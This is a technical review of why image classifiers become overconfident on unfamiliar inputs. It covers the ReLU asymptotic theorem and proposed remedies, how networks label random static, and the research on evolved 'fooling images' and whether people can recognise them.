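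Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the average output, taken over random starting weights, within a fixed bound for every input. Without one, some training sets make that average grow without limit. They also fitted small ordinary networks to curves of one variable. Beyond the data, the predictions of networks without layer normalization continued in a straight line, while those of networks with it levelled off.

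Layer normalization bounds the logits, so the proof that confidence must approach 1 no longer applies, but the network can still be very confident. With two classes, a gap between the logits that levels off at 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

Many newer networks also replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for very positive ones. The theorem doesn't automatically extend to these networks, and Ulmer and Cinà left the question open. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measured a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one. This makes sense because some units have negative incoming weights and so flatten out on the opposite side. Changing from ReLU to GELU is therefore unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

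### Classifiers whose confidence falls with distance

Radial basis function networks, by contrast, give nearly equal probabilities far from their stored examples $x_l$. The formula for their logits shows why:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every stored example, all the exponentials are close to zero. So all the logits are close to zero, and softmax gives each of the *K* classes a probability near 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let *r* be the distance to the nearest stored example, and let *B* be the largest total difference between the weights $c_{kl}$ of any two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/*K* once

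$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{B}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, γ = 1 and *B* = 10, a distance of 2.2 is enough to put every probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

The weakness is the distance itself. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, call the usual straight-line distance between pixel values a relatively bad one for images. Shifting a photo slightly changes many pixels and leaves the teapot a teapot. Their solution was to keep a ReLU classifier for choosing the label and add a second component that estimates the probability *g*(*x*) that an input is familiar. The combined prediction is

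$$p(y \mid x) = g(x)\, p_{\text{ReLU}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - g(x)}{K}$$

When *g* is near zero, every class gets a probability of about 1/*K*, however certain the ReLU network is. The value of *g* comes from two sets of bell curves, one fitted to the training images and the other to a broad collection of other images. The second set is wider, so it outweighs the first far from the training images, and *g* falls to zero. This gives a specific distance beyond which the prediction is proven to be nearly uniform, the first such guarantee for a classifier based on a ReLU network.

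In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) replaced the bell curves with a small ReLU network whose final weights are all negative. The network's hidden values are never negative, so its score falls as they grow, and *g* again falls to zero. A ResNet-50 with this design sorted ImageNet photos into nine types of animal with 97.25 percent accuracy, compared with 96.34 percent after ordinary training. The AUROC for telling these animals from flowers rose from 0.923 to 0.969, but a classifier without the new component, trained to give low confidence on other ImageNet photos, also scored 0.969.

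For valid images, however, the added component does provide a guarantee. The AUROC on the flowers stays at least 0.575 even if an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 0.01. The classifier without the component has no such guarantee, and attacks lowered its AUROC to 0.002.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

The theorem assumes that a network has one fixed set of weights. Training data rarely determine those weights exactly, and a small uncertainty about a slope becomes a large uncertainty about the logit when the input is large. To account for this uncertainty, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained values and averaged the predictions over it. The width of the distribution depends mainly on how sharply the training loss rises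 around the trained weights, so the method works on a network that has already been trained.

For two classes, let *m* be the average gap between the logits and *v* its variance. A standard approximation puts the probability of the first class at

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

In the earlier example the gap is 0.2*x*. Suppose the slope 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.2, so that *v* = 0.04*x*². At *x* = 1 the confidence is still 0.55. At *x* = 25 it is 0.82 instead of 0.993. It levels off at about 0.83 because the top and bottom of the fraction both grow roughly in proportion to *x* when *x* is large. The label doesn't change, because the fraction always has the same sign as *m*.

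Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a limit below 1 exists for two classes, even if only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain, but they did not prove that the limit is low. They also tested networks with more classes on noise multiplied by 2,000. Treating the last layer as uncertain lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.987 to 0.174, where a uniform prediction would give 0.1. For a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, it lowered confidence only from 1.000 to 0.999. Treating all the layers as uncertain lowered the MNIST confidence to between 0.556 and 0.849, depending on the approximation.

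A broader distribution lowers confidence on images far from the training data, but also on familiar ones. The team tuned its width partly to get low confidence on uniform noise, which resembles the noise in the test. Average confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photos also fell, from 0.971 to 0.928.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers strengthened the guarantee by adding a random term whose variance is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance. The bottom of the fraction then grows faster than the top, so the ratio shrinks to zero. Under the approximations used in the proof, confidence falls to exactly 1/*K* for any number of classes *K*.

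The benefit for ordinary unfamiliar images was smaller. The false positive rate at 95 percent is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, this rate for CIFAR-100 fell from 69.5 to 65.8 percent, or to 63.0 percent when noise images were also used to tune the method.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

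Rashid and colleagues kept ordinary fixed weights and changed one logit. An ordinary "none of these" class has a logit that is a weighted sum of the feature vector *f*, like every other class. In their method, PreLoad, the extra class uses the squares of the features:

$$z_{K+1} = w_{K+1} \cdot f^2 + b_{K+1}$$

All the weights in $w_{K+1}$ must be positive. If the features grow in proportion to the distance, the original logits grow at most at the same rate, while the extra logit grows with the square of the distance and so eventually overtakes them.

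Adding a third logit of 0.01*x*² − 3 to the two-class example barely changes the original answer at *x* = 1, where the extra class has a probability of 0.02. At *x* = 25 the first class still has a probability of 0.98, but at *x* = 50 the extra class has 0.999. The extra class is guaranteed to take over eventually, but the distance at which it does so depends on training.

Rashid and colleagues proved that, for any network with this extra class, the probability of an original class cannot approach 1 as the input grows. They also proved that for ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in the original theorem, the extra class becomes the most probable in almost every direction. In their tests on noise multiplied by 10,000, PreLoad's false positive rate at 95 percent was zero for networks trained on each of five image collections, while the rate for ordinary networks was between 99.4 and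 100 percent. Results with an ordinary extra class were inconsistent. For CIFAR-10, its rate averaged 20 percent but varied widely between training runs.

The squared features made little difference on valid images. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, the false positive rate for CIFAR-10 was 51.1 percent for an ordinary network, 6.0 percent for PreLoad and 5.7 percent for the ordinary extra class. For CIFAR-100, the rates were 77.2, 25.9 and 27.5 percent. PreLoad and the ordinary extra class were both trained on 300,000 additional images as examples of "none of these", which probably accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the ordinary network.

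## What happens when pure noise is fed in

The ReLU theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit, so it cannot be used to predict how confident a network will be on ordinary static, whose pixels all lie between black and white. That confidence depends on how the network's filters respond to an image whose neighbouring pixels are unrelated.

### How static differs from a photograph

Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values because they tend to show the same stretch of wall, fur or sky. In white noise, the value of one pixel gives no information about the next. Vision researchers often describe this difference in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given distance. In natural images, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, according to *Natural image statistics for mouse vision*. A pattern that repeats every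 4 pixels has 25 times the frequency of one that repeats every 100, so it has about 1/625 of the power. *Predicting Cortical Dark/Bright Asymmetries from Natural Image Statistics and Early Visual Transforms* defines white noise as having the same power at every frequency. White noise therefore has far more fine detail, relative to its broad shapes, than a typical photo.

### From the first filters to the feature vector

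A first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a patch. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that the expected result is zero for any fixed set of weights if the noise is centred on zero, as it roughly is once software has subtracted the average colour. The typical size of the result depends on its variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j C_{ij}$$

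Here $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of pixels *i* and *j*, which measures how strongly they vary together. In white noise it is zero for any two different pixels, so the variance simplifies to $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, where σ is the standard deviation of each pixel.

Suppose a 7-by-7 filter detects vertical edges using weights of +1 in its three left columns, 0 in the middle column and −1 in its three right columns. If the part of a photo under the filter has a clean edge, with values of σ on the left and −σ on the right, all 42 products are positive and the output is 42σ. On static, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the typical output is √42 σ, or about 6.5σ.

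A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, by contrast, responds more strongly to static than to photos. If neighbouring pixels in a photo have a correlation of 0.95, the filter's typical output is about 0.32σ, compared with 1.41σ on static. Static therefore produces weak responses in filters for large shapes and strong responses in filters for fine grain.

The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, and ResNet-50 then keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of a map. For a photo of a teapot, the surviving values trace the pot's outline, while for static they form an even grain across the whole map. Filters in later layers respond to combinations, such as an edge that bends into a rim. Static contains plenty of short edge fragments, but they line up only by chance, which means many of their contributions to these filters cancel again.

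ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions in each of its last 2,048 maps to produce a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. Noise has the same statistics everywhere in an image and from one image to the next. If the 49 values in a map varied independently, averaging them would cut the variation between noise images to a seventh. The reduction is smaller because the values depend on overlapping regions of the image. Even so, two noise images with completely different pixels should have similar feature vectors.

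Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this kind of clustering in several networks, and for other unfamiliar images as well as noise. They located the centre of the cluster by averaging the feature vectors of uniform noise. Their explanation begins before training, when the random starting weights give all images, familiar or not, nearly the same features. Training then moves the features *F* of an image *x* according to

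$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta(x, x_m)\, \partial_m L$$

The term $\partial_m L$ is the change in features needed for training photo $x_m$, and $\Theta(x, x_m)$ measures how much a weight change made for that photo also changes the features of *x*. When *x* is unlike all the training photos, Θ tends to be small, so the features of *x* stay near their starting point while those of the training photos move away. Huang and colleagues observed this in a small network trained on handwritten digits, where the features of clothing pictures stayed close to the starting point.

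### Which label the noise gets

If all noise images have nearly the same feature vector, they have nearly the same logits and usually the same label. This explains why VGG-16 labeled nearly all of them "doormat", but not why it chose that label over the other 999 classes.

Menn and colleagues noticed that doormats, prayer rugs, chain mail and window screens all contain simple shapes such as grids and squares. They suggested that a network starts from such a class and stays with it unless an image gives further evidence. Fine-grain filters also respond strongly to static, which would favour finely textured objects. But the idea doesn't fit Inception-v4, whose leading labels were "kite", which in ImageNet means the bird of prey, and "envelope".

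*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar preference when uniform noise was added to photos of 16 kinds of object. With heavy noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as "bottle". The favoured category usually changed with the network and the type of distortion, and was not simply the most common category in ImageNet.

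Networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has no doormat or chain mail class, usually label noise as an animal. Menn and colleagues gave 100 noise images to each of four networks. One labelled them all "cat", another labelled them all "bird", and the other two used both labels, mostly "cat". Menn and colleagues suspected that cats and birds appear in so many postures that the network learns few specific features for them. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) reports "bird" for nearly all noise images, even after retraining from different starting weights and with other designs such as VGG-16. The training photos therefore seem to make certain labels more likely for noise, but the design and training of each network also affect the result.

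Small chance resemblances to a class also affect how a network labels noise. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million white-noise images to a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. It labelled most of them "8", perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. They then averaged all the noise images that had received the same label. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like faint versions of those digits, so a noise image labelled "3" tends to have slightly more ink, by chance, where a 3 would have it. Matching real test digits to the ten averages gave the correct answer 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

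One test of ImageNet networks used a million random mixtures of small wave patterns, which are smoother than white noise. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each put all the images into one class, DenseNet-201 put them into two, and ResNet-152 put them into 436. The images were only 32 pixels wide, while the networks had trained on images 224 pixels wide, so these counts may not hold for full-sized white noise. They suggest that some networks spread meaningless patterns over many more classes than others do.

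### How confident networks are on noise

Near-unanimous labels don't imply high confidence. If a network gave every noise image a probability of 0.002 for "doormat" and about 0.001 for each of the other 999 classes, it would label all of them "doormat". Researchers have measured the confidence directly, with very different results:

| Training images | Network | Type of noise | Average confidence | Source |
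|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | Fully connected | Gaussian | 0.91 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| MNIST, 10 classes | Fully connected | Uniform | 0.83 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| MNIST, 10 classes | Convolutional | Blurred | 0.46 | Hein and colleagues |
| SVHN, 10 classes | ResNet | Blurred | 0.72 | Hein and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Wide ResNet | Gaussian | 0.77 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
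| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ResNet | Blurred | 0.83 | Hein and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Wide ResNet | Gaussian | 0.77 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | ResNet | Blurred | 0.61 | Hein and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Inception-v4 | Random | 0.08 for "kite" | *Cautious Deep Learning* |

In Gaussian noise the pixel values follow a bell curve, and in uniform noise every value in a range is equally likely. Hein and colleagues made half of their images from uniform noise and half by shuffling the pixels of training photos. They then blurred the images and stretched the contrast to fill the valid range of pixel values. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the images have soft blotches and are no longer white noise.

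The number of classes explains much of the gap in confidence between ImageNet and the smaller datasets. Suppose the top logit is 4.5 points above all the others, which are tied. With ten classes, confidence is 0.91, the same as the MNIST figure for Gaussian noise. With 100 classes it is 0.48, and with 1,000 it is 0.08, about the same as Inception-v4's figure for "kite". The same lead gives lower confidence when there are more classes because each class adds a term to the denominator of the softmax formula. Inception-v4's probabilities were still far from equal, since its top five classes had a combined probability of 0.196 on average, whereas equal probabilities would give 0.005.

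The size of the noise also affects confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes a test with 10,000 images of Gaussian noise whose pixels had a standard deviation of 1. A network for handwritten digits gave 98.35 percent of them a confidence above 0.5, averaging 92.8 percent on those images. Digit images usually have pixel values from 0 to 1, so about half of the noise pixels were darker than black and some were much brighter than white. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network gave 93.4 percent of the noise images a confidence above 0.5, averaging 84.4 percent. The paper attributes such results to the networks' nearly linear behaviour, which makes confidence grow with the size of the input.

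Static with valid pixel values can also get high confidence. The uniform noise in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test got 0.83, and *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020) reports that standard digit networks generally give a noise image more than 0.9. Hein and colleagues got a lower figure, 0.46, but they used a different design, different noise and a training method that penalizes large weights, so we can't tell which of these lowered it. On CIFAR-10, their blurred noise got slightly higher confidence than Hendrycks and Gimpel's Gaussian noise, so blurring doesn't always lower confidence.

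### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, give a general reason to expect low confidence on unfamiliar images. Suppose a network had to give the same output for every image. Its best choice would be the output with the lowest average training loss:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Kang and colleagues propose that a classifier's outputs tend to approach what they call the optimal constant solution as images become less like the training data. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training photos. For ImageNet, the probabilities would run from about 0.0006 to 0.001.

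The experiments tested the idea on eight datasets. Some test sets contained altered versions of the training subjects, such as CIFAR-10 photos with noise or other distortions, blurred faces, and sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. Others contained new kinds of familiar animals and objects, skin images from patients in different countries, or Amazon reviews by different customers. The models included convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text.

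To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the team trained a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. The score was the average probability that this classifier gave to the correct source, so 0.5 meant that it could not tell them apart and 1 meant that it always could. This is an imperfect measure, since a test set made up of only one sort of familiar photo would also score high. For the distance between a classifier's probabilities $p_k$ and the class shares $q_k$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

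$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\log\frac{p_k(x_i)}{q_k}$$

With ten equally common classes, the distance is zero when the network gives every class the same probability and 2.30 when it is certain of one class. Across the datasets, the distance generally fell as the unfamiliarity score rose.

Shrinking logits alone could produce this result for a classifier, because logits of zero give equal probabilities. Kang and colleagues therefore also trained networks to predict a number and the uncertainty around it. The predicted uncertainty grew as the images became less familiar, approaching the large value that works best when a network must ignore its input. If outputs only shrank towards zero, the predicted uncertainty would have shrunk too.

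The same drift can make a system more cautious if it is trained with the option to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct CIFAR-10 label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A label chosen without looking at the image is right one time in ten and gets an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. As they added noise to the photos, the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it kept choosing labels.

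### How features shrink and biases take over

At each layer, a network multiplies the incoming features φ by a weight matrix *W* and adds fixed numbers *b*, called biases. Only the product *W*φ depends on the image. Kang and colleagues measured its squared size in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos. In the later layers, it shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photos, and it shrank more with each layer.

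Researchers have traced the smaller features of unfamiliar images to a mismatch between those features and the network's weights. Training leaves each weight matrix with a few directions in which it strongly amplifies its input, and the features of training images mostly lie along them. Features of unfamiliar images lie more in other directions, so the matrix passes less of them on. According to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023), training also makes familiar features large because it gathers each class into a tight cluster and spreads the clusters evenly apart, and the features must be long enough to make room for that arrangement.

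In a two-class classifier with equal biases, confidence is 0.998 when the features put one logit 6 points above the other. If the features shrink to a tenth of their size, the gap falls to 0.6 and confidence falls to 0.65, but the predicted label stays the same.

Unequal biases can change the label as well. Suppose the features put the first class 7 points ahead of the second, and the biases reduce that lead by 1. The gap is again 6, and the first class wins with a confidence of 0.998. If the features are a tenth as large, they contribute a lead of only 0.7, so the second class wins by 0.3 points with a confidence of 0.57. This could explain how a network gives nearly all static the same label while scoring that label only slightly above the alternatives.

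If the features shrank to zero, the network would compute its output from the biases alone. Kang and colleagues calculated this output by setting the features at a late layer to zero and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution. The other parts of the pattern also appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions. Networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither showed similar trends.

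Kang and colleagues also proved a result for simplified ReLU networks with two classes and no biases in the hidden layers. When such a network is deep and wide enough, training drives each weight matrix towards a single direction. If an unfamiliar input's features have little component along that direction at any layer, the final output is small. The proof doesn't establish that this happens for unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers consider it likely because training never adjusts the network to those inputs. They also showed that the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, so it matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have a typical mix of labels.

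### Where outputs do not revert

Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images of handwritten digits were an exception to their rule. These images had larger features than ordinary digits at every layer, and the network's outputs moved away from the optimal constant solution. This makes sense because the attack adjusts pixels to produce strong responses in the network.

Impulse noise, which adds random specks to an image, also broke the pattern. In a network that estimates age from faces, it made the features larger, while blurring made them smaller. The network predicted higher ages as the specks increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, any classifier that treats fine grain as strong evidence for some class could assign static to that class with high confidence.

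The confidence figures from Hein and colleagues are further evidence that reversion is only a tendency. For all four of their image collections, average confidence was lower on noise than on familiar test images. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.825 on noise and 0.949 on test images. But 0.825 is still far above the optimal constant solution's 0.1, and it is higher than the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on any of the four collections of unfamiliar photos in the same test, which ranged from 0.738 to 0.800. The CIFAR-100 network was also more confident on noise than on unfamiliar photos. Static looks less like a training image than a photo of a classroom does, so if confidence fell steadily as images became less familiar, it would have been lower on noise than on the photos.

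In the CIFAR-10 network studied in *What do CNN neurons learn*, "bird" did not have the largest final bias, and the product of weights and features for noise was not small. The final biases therefore can't explain the label by themselves. Kang and colleagues' account could still hold, because biases in earlier layers also affect the feature vector and could make it large even when the image contributes little. Setting an earlier layer's features to zero in that network would test this. *BootOOD* (2025), a method for detecting unfamiliar images, trains the network to produce shorter feature vectors for artificial unfamiliar examples, rather than relying on the shrinkage to happen by itself.

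### How shrinking features fit with the ReLU theorem

Kang and colleagues compare images of limited size, and their proof assumes inputs with a length of at most 1, whereas the ReLU theorem concerns inputs whose length grows without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies every feature and every logit by ten. If static produces features a tenth as large as a photo's, multiplying its pixels by ten makes the features as large as the photo's. In the example with equal biases, this returns the logit gap to 6 and confidence to 0.998.

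The range of valid pixel values limits how much stronger noise can raise confidence. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The strongest possible static around mid-grey, with each pixel randomly black or white, has a standard deviation of 0.5. If mid-grey is the zero point of the network's input, switching from uniform noise to this static multiplies the typical input by 1.73. In the same example, that raises the gap from 0.6 to 1.04 and confidence from 0.65 to 0.74. Shifting the average brightness away from mid-grey can have a larger effect, as with the mostly white images in Hein and colleagues' scaling test.

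An ordinary ImageNet classifier will always give static a meaningless label, because it can only choose among the ImageNet classes. It may or may not be highly confident in that label, depending on how strongly the noise activates the later layers, how the biases compare and how many classes share the probability.

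## Unrecognizable images built to get high confidence

Fooling images, unlike random static, come from a deliberate search. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran the best-known search in 2014, hoping to produce recognizable pictures. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that the search mostly produced abstract patterns and static that the network labelled with near certainty.

### How the search worked

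The classifier was a version of AlexNet that correctly labelled 57.4 percent of ImageNet's validation photos. The search program, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, stored the image with the highest probability so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It repeatedly picked a stored image, changed it at random and ran the result through AlexNet. If the new image scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced the stored one. A changed "bagel" image could therefore become the stored image for "pinwheel". The program used only AlexNet's output probabilities.

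The team ran the search with two ways of representing an image. In the first, the program stored three colour values for each pixel of a 256 by 256 image and started with random values. Each change altered about a tenth of the values at first, and this share halved every 1,000 generations. Because the program changed each value independently, the images still looked like static.

In the second method, the program stored a small formula, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The formula combines simple functions. For example, a sine function of the height produces repeating stripes, and a bell curve across the width makes the left and right halves match. One change to the formula can alter the whole picture. This method could produce images that both people and AlexNet recognize. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already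 used such formulas to breed pictures of recognizable objects, and AlexNet often gave those pictures a fitting label.

After 5,000 generations, the patterned images had a median confidence of 88.11 percent across the 1,000 classes. The pixel-by-pixel images had a median of 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, although those for 45 classes reached 99 percent or more. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3 percent on all validation photos and 86.7 percent on the ones it labelled correctly. A confidence threshold that accepts most of AlexNet's correct answers would therefore also accept many of the patterned images.

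Patterned images for dog and cat breeds got lower confidence scores than most. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the many training photos of these animals had made the network harder to fool. They also pointed out that the softmax divides probability among the breeds. If an image gives two similar spaniel breeds equal logits, neither can have a probability above 0.5.

Some of the images make sense once you know the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. An image could get high confidence with only features that separate its class from the other 999, so the search did not have to produce a complete object.

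### Optimized static and random static

The paper's summary mentions "white noise static" that a network labels a lion with certainty. That image came from a long search that began with random noise and altered it over many generations, so it doesn't show that AlexNet would do the same with any static. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) puts the search at 400 images in each of 20,000 generations, which is 8 million images, or 8,000 per class. Even so, most classes ended with low confidence. Ordinary static would seldom be labelled "lion" at all. In tests by Menn and colleagues, VGG-16 labelled nearly all of it "doormat".

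A search finds images that random sampling misses because it can coordinate small changes across all the inputs. Within one region of a ReLU network, the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose there are 150,528 inputs, as in ResNet-50, and each has a weight of either +*w* or −*w* in the gap between "lion" and its nearest rival. Changing every input by a small amount δ in a random direction typically shifts the gap by √150,528 δ*w*, or about 388 δ*w*, because most of the changes cancel. If every input instead changes in the direction that favours "lion", the shift is 150,528 δ*w*, about 388 times as large. Real weights differ in size and large changes cross into other regions, but small coordinated changes still shift the gap more than random ones typically do.

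Gradient ascent finds the helpful directions by calculation. Training keeps the photo fixed and adjusts the weights, while gradient ascent keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image *x* to raise the probability of class *k*:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x}$$

Here η sets the size of each step. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet photo plus very faint noise and repeated the step until confidence reached 99.99 percent. The results were mostly unrecognizable. When they also shrank the pixel values slightly at each step, the images became easier to recognize and average confidence was still 98.6 percent. Recognizable images can therefore also get high confidence, but rewarding only confidence does not steer the search toward them.

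### Newer classifiers and nearly black images

Gupta and colleagues repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also tried a much simpler method that starts with a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random, and replaces it with a random number. If the probability of the chosen class rises, the method keeps the change. After 50,000 tries per class, it had changed only 1.25 to 3.62 percent of the image, depending on the network. The table gives the median confidence in the chosen class.

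| Network | Patterns, 2,000 tries per class | Pixel by pixel, 8,000 tries | Pixel by pixel, 50,000 tries | Dots on black, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The first two results for AlexNet are close to the original 88.11 and 21.59 percent. But with a longer search, the pixel-by-pixel images reached 99.9 percent. The 2014 median was therefore low because the search was shorter, and AlexNet had no general resistance to optimized static.

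ViT-B/16 is the newest of the three designs, but it was the easiest to fool with static or dots. Its layer normalization bounds its logits, so these results also confirm that bounded logits don't prevent a network from classifying a meaningless image with near certainty.

### Whether the images work on other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their patterned images depended on quirks of a single network. They trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4 percent of the images evolved for one copy got the same label from the other, but only 6.1 percent got at least 99 percent confidence from both. When the labels matched, the copy the image was evolved for was nearly always more confident.

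Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7 percent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3 percent of the images evolved for AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance for 1,000 classes. The images therefore contain some features that several networks associate with a class, and some details that affect only the network used in the search.

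Evolving high-confidence images was harder but still possible when the team used the mean confidence of three networks, GoogLeNet and two close relatives of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2 percent, and images for 231 classes had reached 90 percent.

### Training networks on fooling images

One remedy is to train the network with an extra class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class of 9,000 patterned images to ImageNet, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new AlexNet. It classified ordinary photos as accurately as the old one. When they repeated the search on the new network, median confidence in the resulting images was 11.7 percent, down from 88.1 percent. The remedy did not work when the fooling class was the size of an ordinary class.

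The same approach failed on MNIST's handwritten digits. The original network classified unrecognizable evolved images as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. The team added 6,000 of these images to the training set as an eleventh class and trained a second network. They then evolved new images to fool it, added 1,000 of those, and repeated the process until they had trained 15 networks. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the final training set. The median confidence of newly evolved images dropped to 72.5 percent for the fourth network and 76.1 percent for the seventh, but recovered in the next round each time, and was 99.15 percent for the fifteenth.

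Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how easily a network can tell the evolved patterns from its ordinary training images. Smooth, repeating patterns look quite unlike photographs, but a few evolved strokes can look rather like a digit. In a further test that supports this, the retrained AlexNet labelled 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures as fooling images, though it had never trained on any like them and people could recognize what they showed. The network had learned to detect a style of picture rather than pictures with no object in them.

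If so, the remedy should be weaker against images made in other ways. Later results from Gupta and colleagues are mixed. They fine-tuned all three of their networks with a fooling class and ran the searches again. The median confidence for pixel-by-pixel images fell from 79.5 to 2.6 percent on ResNet-50 but stayed above 99 percent on AlexNet and ViT-B/16. Dots on black reached at least 97 percent on every network when the search could run three times as long. Even the patterned images reached 84 percent on AlexNet, far above the 11.7 percent in the earlier experiment by Nguyen's team. That team had trained a new network and heavily over-represented the fooling images, which may explain part of the gap.

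### Whether people can guess the labels

The 2014 paper called its images unrecognizable but did not test whether people could recognize them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the patterned images to about 200 people online. They explained that a machine had named an object in each picture and asked participants to guess its answer. Participants chose the machine's label 74 percent of the time when the alternative was a label taken at random from another image. They also did better than chance when the alternative was the machine's second choice, when they had to choose among all 48 labels, and when the pictures were pixel-by-pixel static. With 48 labels, 88 percent of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

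Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this last figure counts people and doesn't show how rarely each of them agreed with the machine. Someone who guesses blindly gets one of the 48 labels right on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who got at least two right as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those who got exactly one. Blind guessers get two or more right 26 percent of the time and exactly one right 37 percent, so about 45 percent would count as agreeing. The real participants matched the network on about five of the 48 images on average, and none matched it on as many as half.

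Agreement also varied widely between images. The "chain-link fence" image looked like a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Dujmović and colleagues therefore suspected that people were using colour or shape to rule out unlikely labels. They took ten of the images and offered four labels for each. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones. Another 100 people chose between the network's label and three objects that shared visible features with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

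| Test | Experiment by | Agreement by chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | Zhou and Firestone | 50% | 74.2% |
| Network's first or second choice | Zhou and Firestone | 50% | 61.6% |
| All 48 labels | Zhou and Firestone | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Eight images of evolved static | Zhou and Firestone | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| Four labels, three of them random | Dujmović and colleagues | 25% | 49.8% |
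| Four labels that all fit the image's features | Dujmović and colleagues | 25% | 28.5% |

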